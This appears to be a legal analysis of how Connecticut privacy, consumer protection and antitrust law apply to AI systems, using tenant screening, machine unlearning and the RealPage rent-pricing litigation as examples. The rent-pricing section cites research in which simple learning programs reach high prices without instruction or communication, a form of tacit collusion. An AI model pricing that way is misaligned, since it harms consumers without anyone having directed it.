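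Much of the text developers use to train chatbots falls outside the act because "publicly available information" is not personal data. Since October, this category has excluded some material on public websites, such as a post that its author restricted to a specific audience. It has also excluded data created by combining public information with personal data. An ordinary news article about a named resident is still publicly available.

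### Buying data from brokers

Tong's most ambitious claim about training concerns data brokers, companies that sell information about people. According to the memorandum, as quoted by Privacy World, any AI developer, user or "integrator" (a business that combines data from different sources) that buys a dataset containing Connecticut residents' personal information must ensure that the seller gave those residents proper notice.

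This is not explicit in the CTDPA. The act requires each controller to give its own privacy notice, and one provision seems to protect buyers. Under it, a business that receives personal data from a controller "in compliance with" the act is not in violation because of the seller's "transgressions". A developer could argue that a broker's failure to give notice is one of those transgressions.

The Office could answer that defense by arguing that a buyer has not received data in compliance with the act if the people concerned were never told about the sale. It could also rely on the buyer's own duties, regardless of the broker's conduct. The buyer is a controller too, and may use the data only for purposes that someone has disclosed to those people. If they have never heard of the buyer, the broker's notice may be the only one they could have seen, so the buyer has to know what was in it.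 The case is stronger for sensitive data, because the buyer needs consent for its own processing. Checking the broker's notices is therefore good advice, but Tong presents it as a settled duty when the Office would have to argue for it in court.

### Using a model to make decisions about people

Once a model is in use, the most relevant rules are those on profiling. The act defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or behavior. A tenant score is a clear example.

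Residents can opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" an automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The act limits these effects to providing or denying financial or lending services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities and health care. The old version covered only "solely" automated decisions, so a landlord could avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve each score. The legislature deleted "solely" but did not define "automated decision". A landlord who considers a score along with references could still argue that a human made the decision. But the words "in furtherance of" favor the tenant, since profiling can contribute to a decision without settling it.

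It is harder to opt out of profiling in time, because the act requires controllers to put a clear link on their websites for opting out of targeted advertising and data sales, but not for opting out of profiling. The privacy notice must explain how to exercise every right, so an applicant who reads it before applying could opt out, though many will learn about the score only after it has counted against them. A landlord may not turn someone away for opting out, because the act forbids controllers to deny goods or services to people who use their rights.

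Businesses are subject to two kinds of written assessment. One is a data protection assessment, which weighs the benefits of processing against the risks to consumers. The act requires it for processing sensitive data, and for profiling that presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or financial injury, among other harms. This requirement applies to processing activities created after July 1, 2023.

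The 2025 amendments require an impact assessment for any profiling used to make a significant decision. The controller must describe the model's purpose, main inputs and outputs, and known limitations, and explain how it measures the model's performance and monitors the model after deployment. A landlord who bought a screening program from a developer may know little of this, but has to include only what is reasonably known or available. The requirement covers activities created on or after August 1, 2026, so a program that a landlord was already using in July may not need an assessment.

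The Office can demand either assessment if it is relevant to an investigation. The assessments are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so applicants cannot see them. This includes a tenant whom the program rejected, even if the assessment shows the Office that the landlord knew about a disparity.

Controllers may not process personal data in violation of state antidiscrimination law. Since July, another amendment to the act has made evidence of "proactive anti-bias testing", or the lack of it, relevant to any claim or defense under that law. Courts may consider how good and how recent the tests were, and what the business did about the results. Testing remains voluntary, but the other side in a case can now cite a landlord's failure to test. A separate exception lets a controller process personal data to detect or correct bias in profiling, on conditions that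 include deleting the data afterwards and not sharing it with third parties. This makes it easier for a landlord to use the data needed to compare outcomes by race.

### Access, correction and an explanation

A resident can ask a controller whether it processes their personal data, and can see the data, including "any inferences" drawn from them. A score that predicts late rent is an inference, so a rental applicant should be able to obtain theirs. The controller may refuse to reveal a trade secret, and a developer would probably use that exception to protect its formula, but trade secrecy is a less convincing reason to withhold one person's score.

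Residents can also correct inaccurate data. After an automated decision with a significant effect, they also have the right to question the result, learn why the profiling led to it and review the data used. This is potentially a major addition for tenants, because antidiscrimination law does not require landlords to give reasons. But these rights apply only "if feasible", and the act does not define feasibility. A landlord who uses a machine learning model might claim that no explanation is feasible, although approximate methods of explanation exist and lenders already have to use something similar.

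People can have the decision reevaluated only in housing cases. If a program confused an applicant with someone of the same name who had been evicted, the applicant could correct the record and require a new evaluation based on the corrected data. A controller has 45 days to respond to a request and can take another 45 if the request is complex. The act does not require the landlord to keep the apartment vacant during that time, so someone else may have moved in.

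### A rejected tenant asks for deletion

Suppose a Connecticut resident applies for an apartment and provides pay stubs, a Social Security number and two former addresses. The landlord sends them to a screening company, whose program gives the applicant a low score, and the landlord rejects the application. The company has also added the application to the data it uses to train its scoring model. The applicant asks the company to delete everything.

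The first issue is whether the company is a processor or a controller. When it scores applicants on the landlord's instructions, it may be only a processor, and the applicant should then send the request to the landlord. When it trains its own model, it chooses the purpose itself, which makes it a controller for the training data, so the applicant can send the request directly to the company.

The company's best answer is the exemption for consumer reporting. Companies that sell tenant reports are usually consumer reporting agencies under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the CTDPA exempts what they do with information about a person's credit or character. The exemption applies only to the extent that the activity is both "regulated" and "authorized" by the federal act. Preparing the report on this applicant is exempt. It is less clear whether training is, because the federal act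 governs how agencies compile and share reports but does not expressly authorize them to train models on old files. The Office could argue that training is outside the exemption, and the company would respond that it cannot produce accurate reports without a model. If the company wins, the applicant can dispute errors under federal law but cannot make the company delete accurate information.

If the exemption does not cover training, the request goes through these steps:

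1. The company checks the applicant's identity. If it cannot do so with commercially reasonable efforts, it may ask for more information.
2. It complies or refuses within 45 days, unless it extends the period.
3. If it refuses, it must give its reason and explain how to appeal. It has 60 days to decide an appeal. If it rejects the appeal, it must tell the applicant how to send a complaint to the attorney general.

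The right covers personal data "provided by, or obtained about" the consumer, which includes the pay stubs and addresses. If the data came from somebody else, such as a former landlord, the company can either delete them and keep a minimal record to make sure they stay deleted, or keep them and stop using them for any purpose that the act does not exempt. Internal research is an exempt purpose, so the company might claim a right to keep training on data that the applicant believes are gone.

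Eviction records raise a further problem because court files are public, and until October 2026 the applicant had no right to have them deleted. Residents can now have a business delete public information that it offers for sale, along with inferences from it. As written, that right covers an eviction history in a tenant report, but the exemption for consumer reporting may still block the request.

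It is still unclear what happens to the model. Connecticut defines personal data as information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. A scoring model consists mainly of numbers that reflect thousands of applications, and usually nobody could connect any of them to one applicant. The argument that a model contains personal data is much stronger if it has memorized a record and can reproduce it. California's legislature specified in 2024 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, but Connecticut's definition has no such wording. The clearest duty is therefore to delete the application from the training dataset, so that later versions of the model are built without it. Tong's view that deletion rights survive training may go further, and Privacy World notes that the memorandum's position presents particular challenges for deletion.

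### What removing data from a model involves

Deleting a row from a database does not change a model that a company has already trained on it. If the model is very simple, the company could subtract a person's contribution. Suppose the model is just an average. If 120 of 1,000 past tenants paid late, it predicts a 12 percent chance of late payment. When one of the late payers asks for deletion, the company recalculates using 119 out of 999 and gets 11.9 percent, the same result as if that person had never been in the data.

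This is not possible with most machine learning models. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps, and the effect of each record depends on the steps before it, so there is no separate contribution to subtract afterward. The dependable solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. This is a minor inconvenience for a scoring model that trains in an hour on an ordinary computer, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, and nobody would do it for each request.

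Machine unlearning is the study of ways to remove data from a trained model with less computation than full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and combined their predictions. To remove a record, they only had to retrain the model that had used it. On a dataset of shopping records, this was about 4.6 times as fast as retraining everything. The removal is exact because no remaining model was trained on the deleted record. However, the company has to set up its system this way before anyone asks for deletion, and the method can make predictions less accurate on harder tasks.

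Other, less dependable methods adjust a finished model until it behaves approximately as if the record had been absent. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With methods designed to keep the models useful, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent, because much of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

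Verifying that a company has removed a record's influence from a model is a separate problem. An outsider can look for signs that the model was trained on the record, such as unusually high confidence about it. Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, found that common tests of this kind overstated how well unlearning protected people, because good average results concealed individual records that were still exposed. Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone that a company removed a record. They concluded that an auditor has to examine the procedure the company followed. Even that check can be fooled. Binchi Zhang and colleagues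 (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile*, designed ways for a dishonest company to pass verification while keeping what its model had learned from the data.

These findings are less discouraging for the rejected tenant than they sound. A tenant-scoring model is usually small enough to retrain, and the Office could check the retraining by asking for the training dataset and the records of the new run. The tenant can't demand these and would have to take the company's word. Deletion would also do little for the tenant's prospects, because removing one application out of 50,000 would hardly change anyone's score. If the score was based on a mistake, correcting it and evaluating the tenant again would help much more.

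### Banks, insurers and other exemptions

The CTDPA has many exemptions besides the one for consumer reporting. It does not apply to state and local government bodies, nonprofits, colleges, or health care providers and health plans covered by the federal health privacy law. Two further groups of exemptions exclude most of the credit and insurance decisions that Tong lists in the memorandum from the law.

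Until July 2026, the act exempted every financial institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on how financial companies handle customers' personal information. The legislature narrowed this exemption to the data that the federal law covers, as the Office had requested. At the same time, it exempted insurers, their affiliates and insurance agents, whatever data they use. Banks and credit unions are also exempt if they engage only in financial activities, are overseen by a banking regulator and have a program for complying with that regulator's data requirements.

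Among lenders, the change mainly affects those that are not banks, such as online lenders and mortgage companies. Law360's *How Cos. Can Prep For Conn. Data Privacy Amendments* explains that these businesses must now review their data type by type, and gives marketing analytics as an example of an activity to reassess. Loan application information is normally still exempt because the federal law covers it, and credit reports have their own exemption. An online lender might have to let residents opt out of profiling based on their browsing, but not out of the model that approves or refuses their loans.

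The act's list of significant decisions is therefore misleading if read alone. The list includes lending and insurance, but the act exempts the businesses that make most of those decisions, or the data they use. It also includes employment, but the act exempts data that a business processes for someone's job application, as long as the business uses the data in that context. A developer that reused old résumés to train a product for other employers might lose that exemption. The act adds most to the discrimination statutes in housing, though even there the screening company can often rely on the exemption for consumer reporting. The act applies more easily to the landlord's own use of applicants' data.

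These exemptions do not affect the civil rights laws, and exempt businesses must follow other privacy rules. Insurers, for example, come under the state's Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act, which Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide* lists separately. Still, the Office cannot use the CTDPA to demand an insurer's impact assessment or make a bank honor an opt-out. According to a press release from the Connecticut Attorney General, the Office's recommendations to the legislature included "eliminating entity-level exemptions", which excuse a whole organization rather than certain data.

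### Security and leaks through a model's outputs

Two older statutes apply more widely. One is the Safeguards Law, section 42-471 of the Connecticut General Statutes, which requires anyone who possesses another person's personal information to protect it from misuse by third parties. It has no size threshold, so it covers even a landlord with one tenant. State agencies are exempt, and a financial institution counts as complying if its safeguards meet the federal standard, according to FindLaw's *Safeguarding of personal information*. The CTDPA separately requires controllers to maintain reasonable security.

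Tong interprets the duty of security as covering what AI systems produce. Charfoos and Reed quote the memorandum as telling companies to prevent "data leaks and errant outputs". Language models can leak data because they sometimes memorize parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2 just by querying it, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. A tenant-scoring program that returns a single number is much less likely to reveal a record in this way.

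The Breach Notification Law defines a breach as unauthorized access to, or acquisition of, computerized data containing personal information that is not protected by encryption or a similar method, according to the statute's text in Justia's *Breach of security re computerized data containing personal information* (2023). A business must notify affected residents within 60 days of discovering a breach and must tell the attorney general no later than it notifies the residents. If the breach exposed Social Security numbers, the business must also offer at least 24 months of free identity theft services, according to the law firm Constangy. A company that holds data for somebody else, as a screening company may do for a landlord, must alert the data's owner immediately.

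Suppose a leasing chatbot shows one user another applicant's name and Social Security number. If the chatbot retrieved the number from a connected database, the user has acquired data they had no authority to see, which fits the definition well. If the chatbot's model had memorized the number during training, the landlord might argue that the user was allowed to ask questions and never accessed a file. That seems a weak defense, because the law covers unauthorized acquisition as well as access, and the user still obtained the number. Encrypting the stored model would not help if the model prints the number in plain text.

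The breach law covers only specific types of information, which Orrick summarizes as financial, health and government data, biometrics and account log-ins. A chatbot that revealed only an applicant's rental score would probably not trigger it, though the CTDPA's security rule might still apply. If the chatbot invented an eviction, nobody's data would have leaked, and the applicant would need the right to correction instead.

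The deadline may also be hard to apply, because a leak through a chatbot can look like an ordinary conversation. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Attorney General Releases 2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report* reports that the Office starts the notice period when a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, not when it determines which personal information was affected. A landlord who receives a complaint about a strange answer from the chatbot should therefore count the 60 days from the complaint.

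## The attorney general's case on deception, unfair practices and price-fixing

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act* (CUTPA) is the state's general ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct, and it covers advertising, selling and renting. It is much broader than the discrimination and privacy statutes because it applies to businesses of any size, and a case under it need not involve personal data or a protected characteristic. Most disputes will be about what counts as deceptive or unfair, since few people would deny that a false advertisement is illegal even if a program wrote it.

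### Deception

Connecticut courts judge deception by a test from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, on a point that is likely to affect their decisions.

A business can be liable for a false claim even if it does not know the claim is false. If a leasing chatbot tells applicants that a deposit is refundable when it is not, the landlord cannot escape liability just by showing that no employee wrote the message. But carelessness alone may not always be enough. The state's Appellate Court has said a negligent misstatement can support damages if aggravating factors accompany it.

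Failing to disclose something is deceptive only if the business had a duty to disclose it. CUTPA's general ban therefore doesn't require every business to tell customers that it uses AI.

### Unfairness

A practice can also be unfair without misleading anyone. Connecticut courts apply the "cigarette rule", which the FTC devised in 1964 and which has three criteria:

- whether the practice offends public policy, as statutes, court decisions or other established ideas of fairness define it;
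- whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous;
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

Under the cigarette rule, a practice can be unfair because it meets one criterion strongly or all three to a lesser degree. The FTC changed its approach in 1980, as Wiggin and Dana's *The Second Prong of the Cigarette Rule* recounts, and now requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A bar journal article, *Unfair Acts or Practices Under CUTPA* (2021), called the cigarette rule obsolete and urged Connecticut to follow the FTC. The Connecticut Supreme Court has held that the cigarette rule remains the standard unless the legislature replaces it.

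The public policy criterion helps the Office because it allows arguments based on the policies behind other statutes. For example, the Office could argue that a rental algorithm is unfair because it offends the policy behind the housing discrimination law, even if that law does not cover the algorithm.

A case against the insurer The Hartford suggests how far a court might accept the Office's argument. Auto body shops sued over the hourly labor rates that the insurer's appraisers used. According to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw, the jury rejected the claims of immoral conduct and unjustified injury, so its verdict for the shops rested on public policy. The Connecticut Supreme Court then ruled for the insurer because the regulation the shops relied on did not prohibit the practice. The Office would likewise have to identify a public policy that covers the algorithm.

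The legislature also told courts to be "guided by" the FTC's interpretations of federal law, which may become awkward for the Office. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. State Attorneys General (2026) stressed in a comment in response their long partnership with the FTC against unfair and deceptive practices. A new FTC policy would not automatically change Connecticut law, since the state's courts have treated federal law as a minimum and have kept the cigarette rule for decades after the FTC stopped using it.

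### Who can sue, and for what

Tong needs a request from the commissioner of consumer protection to sue under CUTPA, but he can bring a civil rights case under section 3-129g without another official's cooperation. The commissioner can also act without going to court, by holding a hearing and ordering the business to stop. The commissioner can order restitution if the amount involved is under $10,000 and, since 2024, can impose a civil penalty.

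The state can obtain an injunction, restitution and attorney's fees in court. It can also seek a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation if the violation was wilful, which includes cases where the business should have known that its conduct was illegal. Intent matters more to the penalty than to liability. A business that disobeys an injunction faces a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

Private plaintiffs do not have to put an exact figure on their financial loss. A buyer who received something different from what the seller promised has suffered such a loss, but emotional distress does not count as one. The court can award attorney's fees, as well as punitive damages if the business acted recklessly or intentionally. Plaintiffs can also bring class actions.

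Private suits must be filed within three years of the violation, with no extension for late discovery. This is an obstacle in cases about software, whose faults can stay hidden for years. According to Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session*, most of the AI provisions that the legislature added to CUTPA's enforcement scheme in 2026, including parts of Public Act 26-15 and limits on personalized pricing, do not allow private suits.

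### Tong's examples

According to Orrick, the memorandum's examples include misrepresented products, false reviews, predictive pricing in emergencies and deceptive business opportunities. Some of these are much easier to prove than others.

**False reviews.** A shop that has a chatbot write 200 five-star reviews from invented customers is committing a familiar kind of deception. Tong joined a coalition of 22 attorneys general that backed an FTC rule against such reviews (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Seeks Stronger Rules Against Fake and Deceptive Consumer Reviews*, 2023), and the FTC adopted one in 2024. It is less clear when the developer of a review-writing tool is responsible. The FTC brought a case against Rytr over such a tool in 2024 but set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

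Charging a high price is generally legal, so the Office would look first to statutes on emergency pricing. Gasoline sellers, for example, may not charge an "unconscionably excessive" price during an abnormal market disruption. That ban applied from May 14 to June 14, 2026, according to a notice from the Connecticut Attorney General. Another statute restricts retail price increases in areas under a disaster declaration.

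These laws apply only from certain dates, and a predictive program can raise prices before then. If a store's software reads a storm forecast and doubles the price of generators the day before the governor declares an emergency, the Office would probably have to argue that the increase was unfair under the cigarette rule. A Connecticut trial court once held that selling to a consumer with unequal bargaining power at an unconscionable price is an unfair practice, which could support that argument.

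A typical business opportunity case would involve a seller who charges $20,000 for an online store "run by AI" and promises earnings that buyers never see. The FTC sued Air AI over similar claims in August 2025. CUTPA is less useful if the seller offers shares or other securities, because Connecticut's courts have excluded securities sales from the act. *Attorney General Tong Warns Connecticut Against Investment Scams on Meta Platforms* describes scammers using deepfakes to sell investments, and many of those schemes would probably fall under securities law instead.

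### Pleading a false claim about accuracy

Suppose a developer sells tenant-screening software to Connecticut landlords. Its website says that fewer than 1 in 100 of its reports contain another person's eviction record. In January the developer's own test finds 8 in 100, but the claim stays on the website until December. If the commissioner asked the Office to sue, the complaint could make these allegations:

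1. The developer advertised and sold the software in Connecticut, which is trade or commerce.
2. The claim was likely to mislead a reasonable landlord, because it gave a specific error rate without qualification.
3. The claim was material, because landlords buy screening software to get accurate records.
4. From January on, the violation was wilful, because the developer had the test results and should have known that its advertising was illegal.

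The complaint could also cite the CUTPA regulations, which list advertising methods that automatically count as unfair practices, according to the State of Connecticut's *Advertising Basics*.

If 400 landlords each paid $600 after the January test, the Office could ask for $240,000 in restitution. It could also ask for penalties, but CUTPA does not specify how to count violations. The Office could count each sale as a violation, for a maximum penalty of $2 million, while the developer would answer that one advertisement is one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000.

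A tenant rejected by a landlord because of someone else's eviction might also sue the developer. The Connecticut Supreme Court has ruled that a plaintiff need not have done business with the defendant, but the injury cannot be too remote from the unfair practice. The tenant would have to show a financial loss and link it to the false advertising, which was aimed at landlords.

### The Texas settlement and a later case

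Texas used its general consumer law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, in a similar dispute, as Buchalter notes. In September 2024, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Paxton's office called its investigation the first of its kind into generative AI in health care.

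Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. The state alleged that this figure and similar ones were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would tell customers about known harmful uses of its products, and would either explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises or have an independent auditor check them.

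The settlement is a useful example for Tong because it shows that a general consumer law was enough to investigate an AI company and change its marketing. It is a weak precedent, though, because no court decided whether the error rate was false or what evidence would prove it.

Massachusetts went further in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over alleged violations of consumer protection and fair lending laws. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by considering the average loan default rate at their colleges. Earnest agreed to new controls and testing for its models. The case concerned lending decisions as well as what the company told customers, so it is closer to the uses of AI that most concern Tong. It also ended without a court ruling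 on the state's theory.

### Insurers, banks and other regulated businesses

The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) exempts transactions that are "otherwise permitted under law" as administered by a regulator, and the business has to prove that the exemption applies. A business is not exempt merely because it is regulated, since the Connecticut Supreme Court has held that CUTPA covers banks.

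The Office has a harder case against insurers. They are subject to both CUTPA and the Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that misconduct in insurance cannot support a CUTPA claim unless it violates that act or another insurance statute. The Office must therefore show that an insurer's pricing model violates an insurance law, not just that it is "unfair" under the cigarette rule. For complaints about claims handling, the insurance act often requires proof of a general business practice, and the fact that a program applies uniform rules could help prove one.

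CUTPA covers the business side of medicine and law but not malpractice. The Office can use it against a clinic that falsely advertises that its AI detects 99 percent of tumors, but a patient whose doctor misses a tumor by trusting the program too much needs a malpractice claim. Municipal housing authorities are exempt, so their tenants cannot use CUTPA against them over a screening program.

### Price-fixing requires an agreement

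The Connecticut Antitrust Act forbids every "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. It also forbids monopolization, which a single company can commit. According to Privacy World, however, Tong's examples all involve using AI "in coordination with competitors".

The Office has more independence here than under CUTPA, because the act directs the attorney general to investigate and sue without waiting for a request. A court can fine an individual up to $100,000 and a company up to $1 million. Anyone harmed financially by a violation, including a consumer, can recover three times the loss. The state can also seek damages for harm to its general economy, which federal antitrust law does not allow.

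Connecticut's Supreme Court once barred a computer buyer from suing the maker of preinstalled software because the buyer had dealt only with the retailer. Since 2018, defendants in most antitrust damages cases have not been able to use that defense. A tenant may therefore be able to sue the company behind a landlord's pricing program despite never having dealt with it.

Connecticut's courts follow federal decisions when they interpret the act. Price-fixing among competitors is illegal under those decisions even if the price is reasonable, but charging the same high price as a competitor is legal if each business decides independently.

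### An example with two landlords

Avery and Blake each own 100 similar apartments in the same town. Each can charge $2,000 or $2,200 a month. The table shows Avery's monthly income for each combination of rents, and Blake's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Blake charges $2,000 | Blake charges $2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Avery charges $2,000 | 95 apartments rented, $190,000 | 100 rented, $200,000 |
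| Avery charges $2,200 | 80 rented, $176,000 | 90 rented, $198,000 |

Whatever Blake does, Avery earns more that month by charging $2,000. The same is true for Blake, so competition should keep rents at $2,000 and each landlord's income at $190,000. Each would earn $8,000 more if they could rely on each other to charge $2,200.

Suppose Avery and Blake both subscribe to the same pricing program. Each gives the software company actual rents and vacancies, understanding that the other does the same and that both will follow the recommendations. The program recommends a monthly rent of $2,200 to both. Avery and Blake have never spoken, but a court could find that they made an agreement through the software company. After a year, 180 tenants would have overpaid by $200 a month, or $432,000 in total, and the landlords and the software company could owe three times that amount.

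In a different version, Avery and Blake each build their own program, which uses only advertised rents. Avery's program tries cutting the rent to $2,000. Avery earns $2,000 more in the first month, but Blake's program then matches the cut, and Avery earns $8,000 less each month than before. Both programs learn that cutting rents reduces earnings, and both return to $2,200. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market could reach high prices this way without communicating or being instructed to collude.

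The tenants pay the same rent in both versions, but the second probably does not violate the antitrust act, because nobody agreed to anything. The Office could try CUTPA, which also forbids "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. But it would have to explain why a landlord acts unfairly by declining to cut its own rent, and a court might well be reluctant to accept that argument.

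Many real cases fall between these versions. Competitors may buy the same program without any understanding about how the others will use it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over shared pricing software. Each hotel had licensed the software separately, and the guests did not claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. The cases against RealPage are stronger mainly because they involve the pooling of such data.

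### The RealPage litigation

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed class actions against the company and about 50 large apartment owners and managers (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Justice Department filed its own suit in August 2024. In January 2025 the suit expanded to include six large landlords, and Connecticut was one of the ten states taking part (Connecticut Public 2025).

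The states' theory, set out in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company, LivCor* (2026), resembles the first version of the Avery and Blake example. On this theory, landlords gave RealPage confidential data, knowing that it would use the data to recommend rents to their competitors, because they expected to benefit from the competitors' data in turn. The states also allege that landlords discussed rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings directly with one another. This matters because it gives the states evidence of coordination that does not depend on how the algorithm works.

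The main settlements so far are these:

| Who settled | With whom | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Greystar, November 2025 | Nine states, including Connecticut | $7 million |
| RealPage, November 2025 | Justice Department | No more rent recommendations based on competitors' sensitive nonpublic data |
| LivCor, June 2026 | Nine states, including Connecticut | $7 million, no use of such software, and cooperation against the remaining defendants |
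| RealPage and landlords, approved October 2026 | Tenants' class action | $359,925,000 and changes in business practices |

The federal agreement also requires RealPage to stop conducting market surveys to gather such data, according to ProPublica. Connecticut and the other states did not join it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nevada had accepted weaker limits in its own settlement. RealPage may keep using nonpublic data for Nevada clients if the data are anonymous, aggregated and at least three months old, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Secures Relief for Tenants, Reaches Settlement in Lawsuit*.

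Connecticut's direct stake in some of these settlements is small. Greystar manages nearly 950,000 apartments nationwide but only 849 in the state. LivCor manages none there, though Connecticut is due to receive $486,759 of LivCor's payment. The limits on how landlords may use pricing software are probably worth more to the state's tenants than Connecticut's share of the money.

The tenants' settlement covers people across the country who rented at properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court "has not decided who is right or wrong", according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The theory was strong enough to make large companies pay, but the settlements don't resolve the central legal question.

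The states' case may still resolve that question. RealPage argued that its agreement with the Justice Department had left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states asked the federal court in North Carolina to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Another landlord, Willow Bridge, settled with the Justice Department in July 2026. A separate suit by the District of Columbia was set for a jury trial in March 2027, but the judge has canceled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

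### Connecticut's ban on some rent-setting software

Since January 1, 2026, Connecticut's antitrust act has prohibited using a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels for homes. The ban covers software that uses competitors' nonpublic data in its calculations, such as actual rents, occupancy and lease dates, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). Violations carry the act's usual penalties.

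Home builders objected to an earlier version of the ban, saying that it was too broad and would hurt small landlords who use software to price their apartments, Connecticut Public (2025) reported. The law that passed has no exemption for small landlords, according to Baker McKenzie, but it lets all landlords use programs that rely on public data. It also allows reports that publish existing rents in aggregate without recommending future ones, and software that calculates rent or income limits for affordable housing programs.

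The ban makes the first version of the Avery and Blake example much easier to prosecute. The Office would have to show that the program used competitors' nonpublic data to set rents, but not that the two landlords had an agreement. The second version remains legal under the ban because their separate programs use only advertised rents. The ban covers only housing, so if two hotels or grocery stores shared a similar program, the Office would still have to prove an agreement.

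## Whether Connecticut also needed new AI laws

The memorandum came out during a legislative session, and both sides of the debate over new AI laws could use it. If discrimination law already covers a program that screens résumés, as Tong maintains, a separate statute for such programs may be redundant. But a ban on discrimination does little for people who can't tell when someone has broken it. A week later, the legislature's General Law Committee held a hearing on Senate Bill 5, which became Public Act 26-15. Two of the trade groups that testified cited Tong's reading of the law.

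### The case that existing law was enough

Within two days of the memorandum, Chris Davis, vice president of public policy at the employers' association CBIA, said Tong had confirmed that existing laws provide "meaningful protections". Davis added that further rules would be hard on small employers without lawyers on staff. He later testified that the bill's rules on automated employment decisions were unnecessary because state law already protects employees, according to the summary of testimony in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). The Connecticut Bankers Association cited the memorandum in questioning whether those rules were needed, and added that banks' use of AI is already heavily regulated.

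This argument is strongest on the ban itself, because a second ban would add little except new definitions to argue about. The New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, a trade group, objected that the bill's phrase "substantial factor" was vague and that no clear standards exist for anti-bias testing. The objection about testing has some merit. In the smaller version of the warehouse example, with 25 applicants in each group, the program fails the four-fifths rule but the gap could easily be due to chance, so an employer told to test for bias would not know whether the program had passed.

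Cost is the other main objection. A restaurant that hires six people a year cannot spread the expense of preparing a notice over thousands of applicants, as a large company can. The state's restaurant association gave the committee examples of how the bill could affect a small bistro. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, said many of its members already use automated tools to screen applicants and schedule shifts. It saw "no evident reason" for new rules that would add costs for organizations short of staff and money.

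Governor Lamont was more worried about investment. He had threatened to veto the 2025 bill over concerns that it could hamper innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Sen. Hwang Warns AI Bill Could Undermine CT's Innovation Economy* (2026) reports that Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican, made a similar objection to the 2026 bill. A small state has reason to worry, because an AI company can easily set up somewhere else. The concern is hard to test, since a company that decides against Connecticut usually leaves no record of why.

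### The case for new duties

Supporters of the bill could accept everything Tong said about existing law and still see a problem. In the larger version of the warehouse example, 128 of the 200 applicants in group B are rejected. None of them knows that a program screened their résumé, that it deducted points for career breaks, or that it passed group A far more often. They have 300 days to file a complaint with the CHRO but no particular reason to think they should.

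Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff stressed this point when the bill became law, saying it "ensures workers know when AI is making decisions about their careers". The committee's report compares the bill with the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which since 1970 has given people a right to know and dispute the information lenders use to judge them.

Supporters also wanted employers to look for bias before anyone complained. The threat of a lawsuit motivates an employer to test its software only if a lawsuit seems likely, and applicants who don't know about the software rarely sue. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, asked the committee to require impact assessments before employers use these tools. He also wanted meaningful human review of AI decisions. Several unions and the advocacy group Connecticut Voices for Children asked for a private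 right of action, which would let workers sue under the new rules instead of depending on the state to enforce them.

The supporters identified a gap, but notice alone would not fill it. A disparate impact claim requires a comparison with other applicants, which an applicant still cannot make after learning that a program scored their résumé. The unions' demand for assessments was therefore more important to their case than the demand for notice, and also more expensive for employers.

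### Where Tong stood

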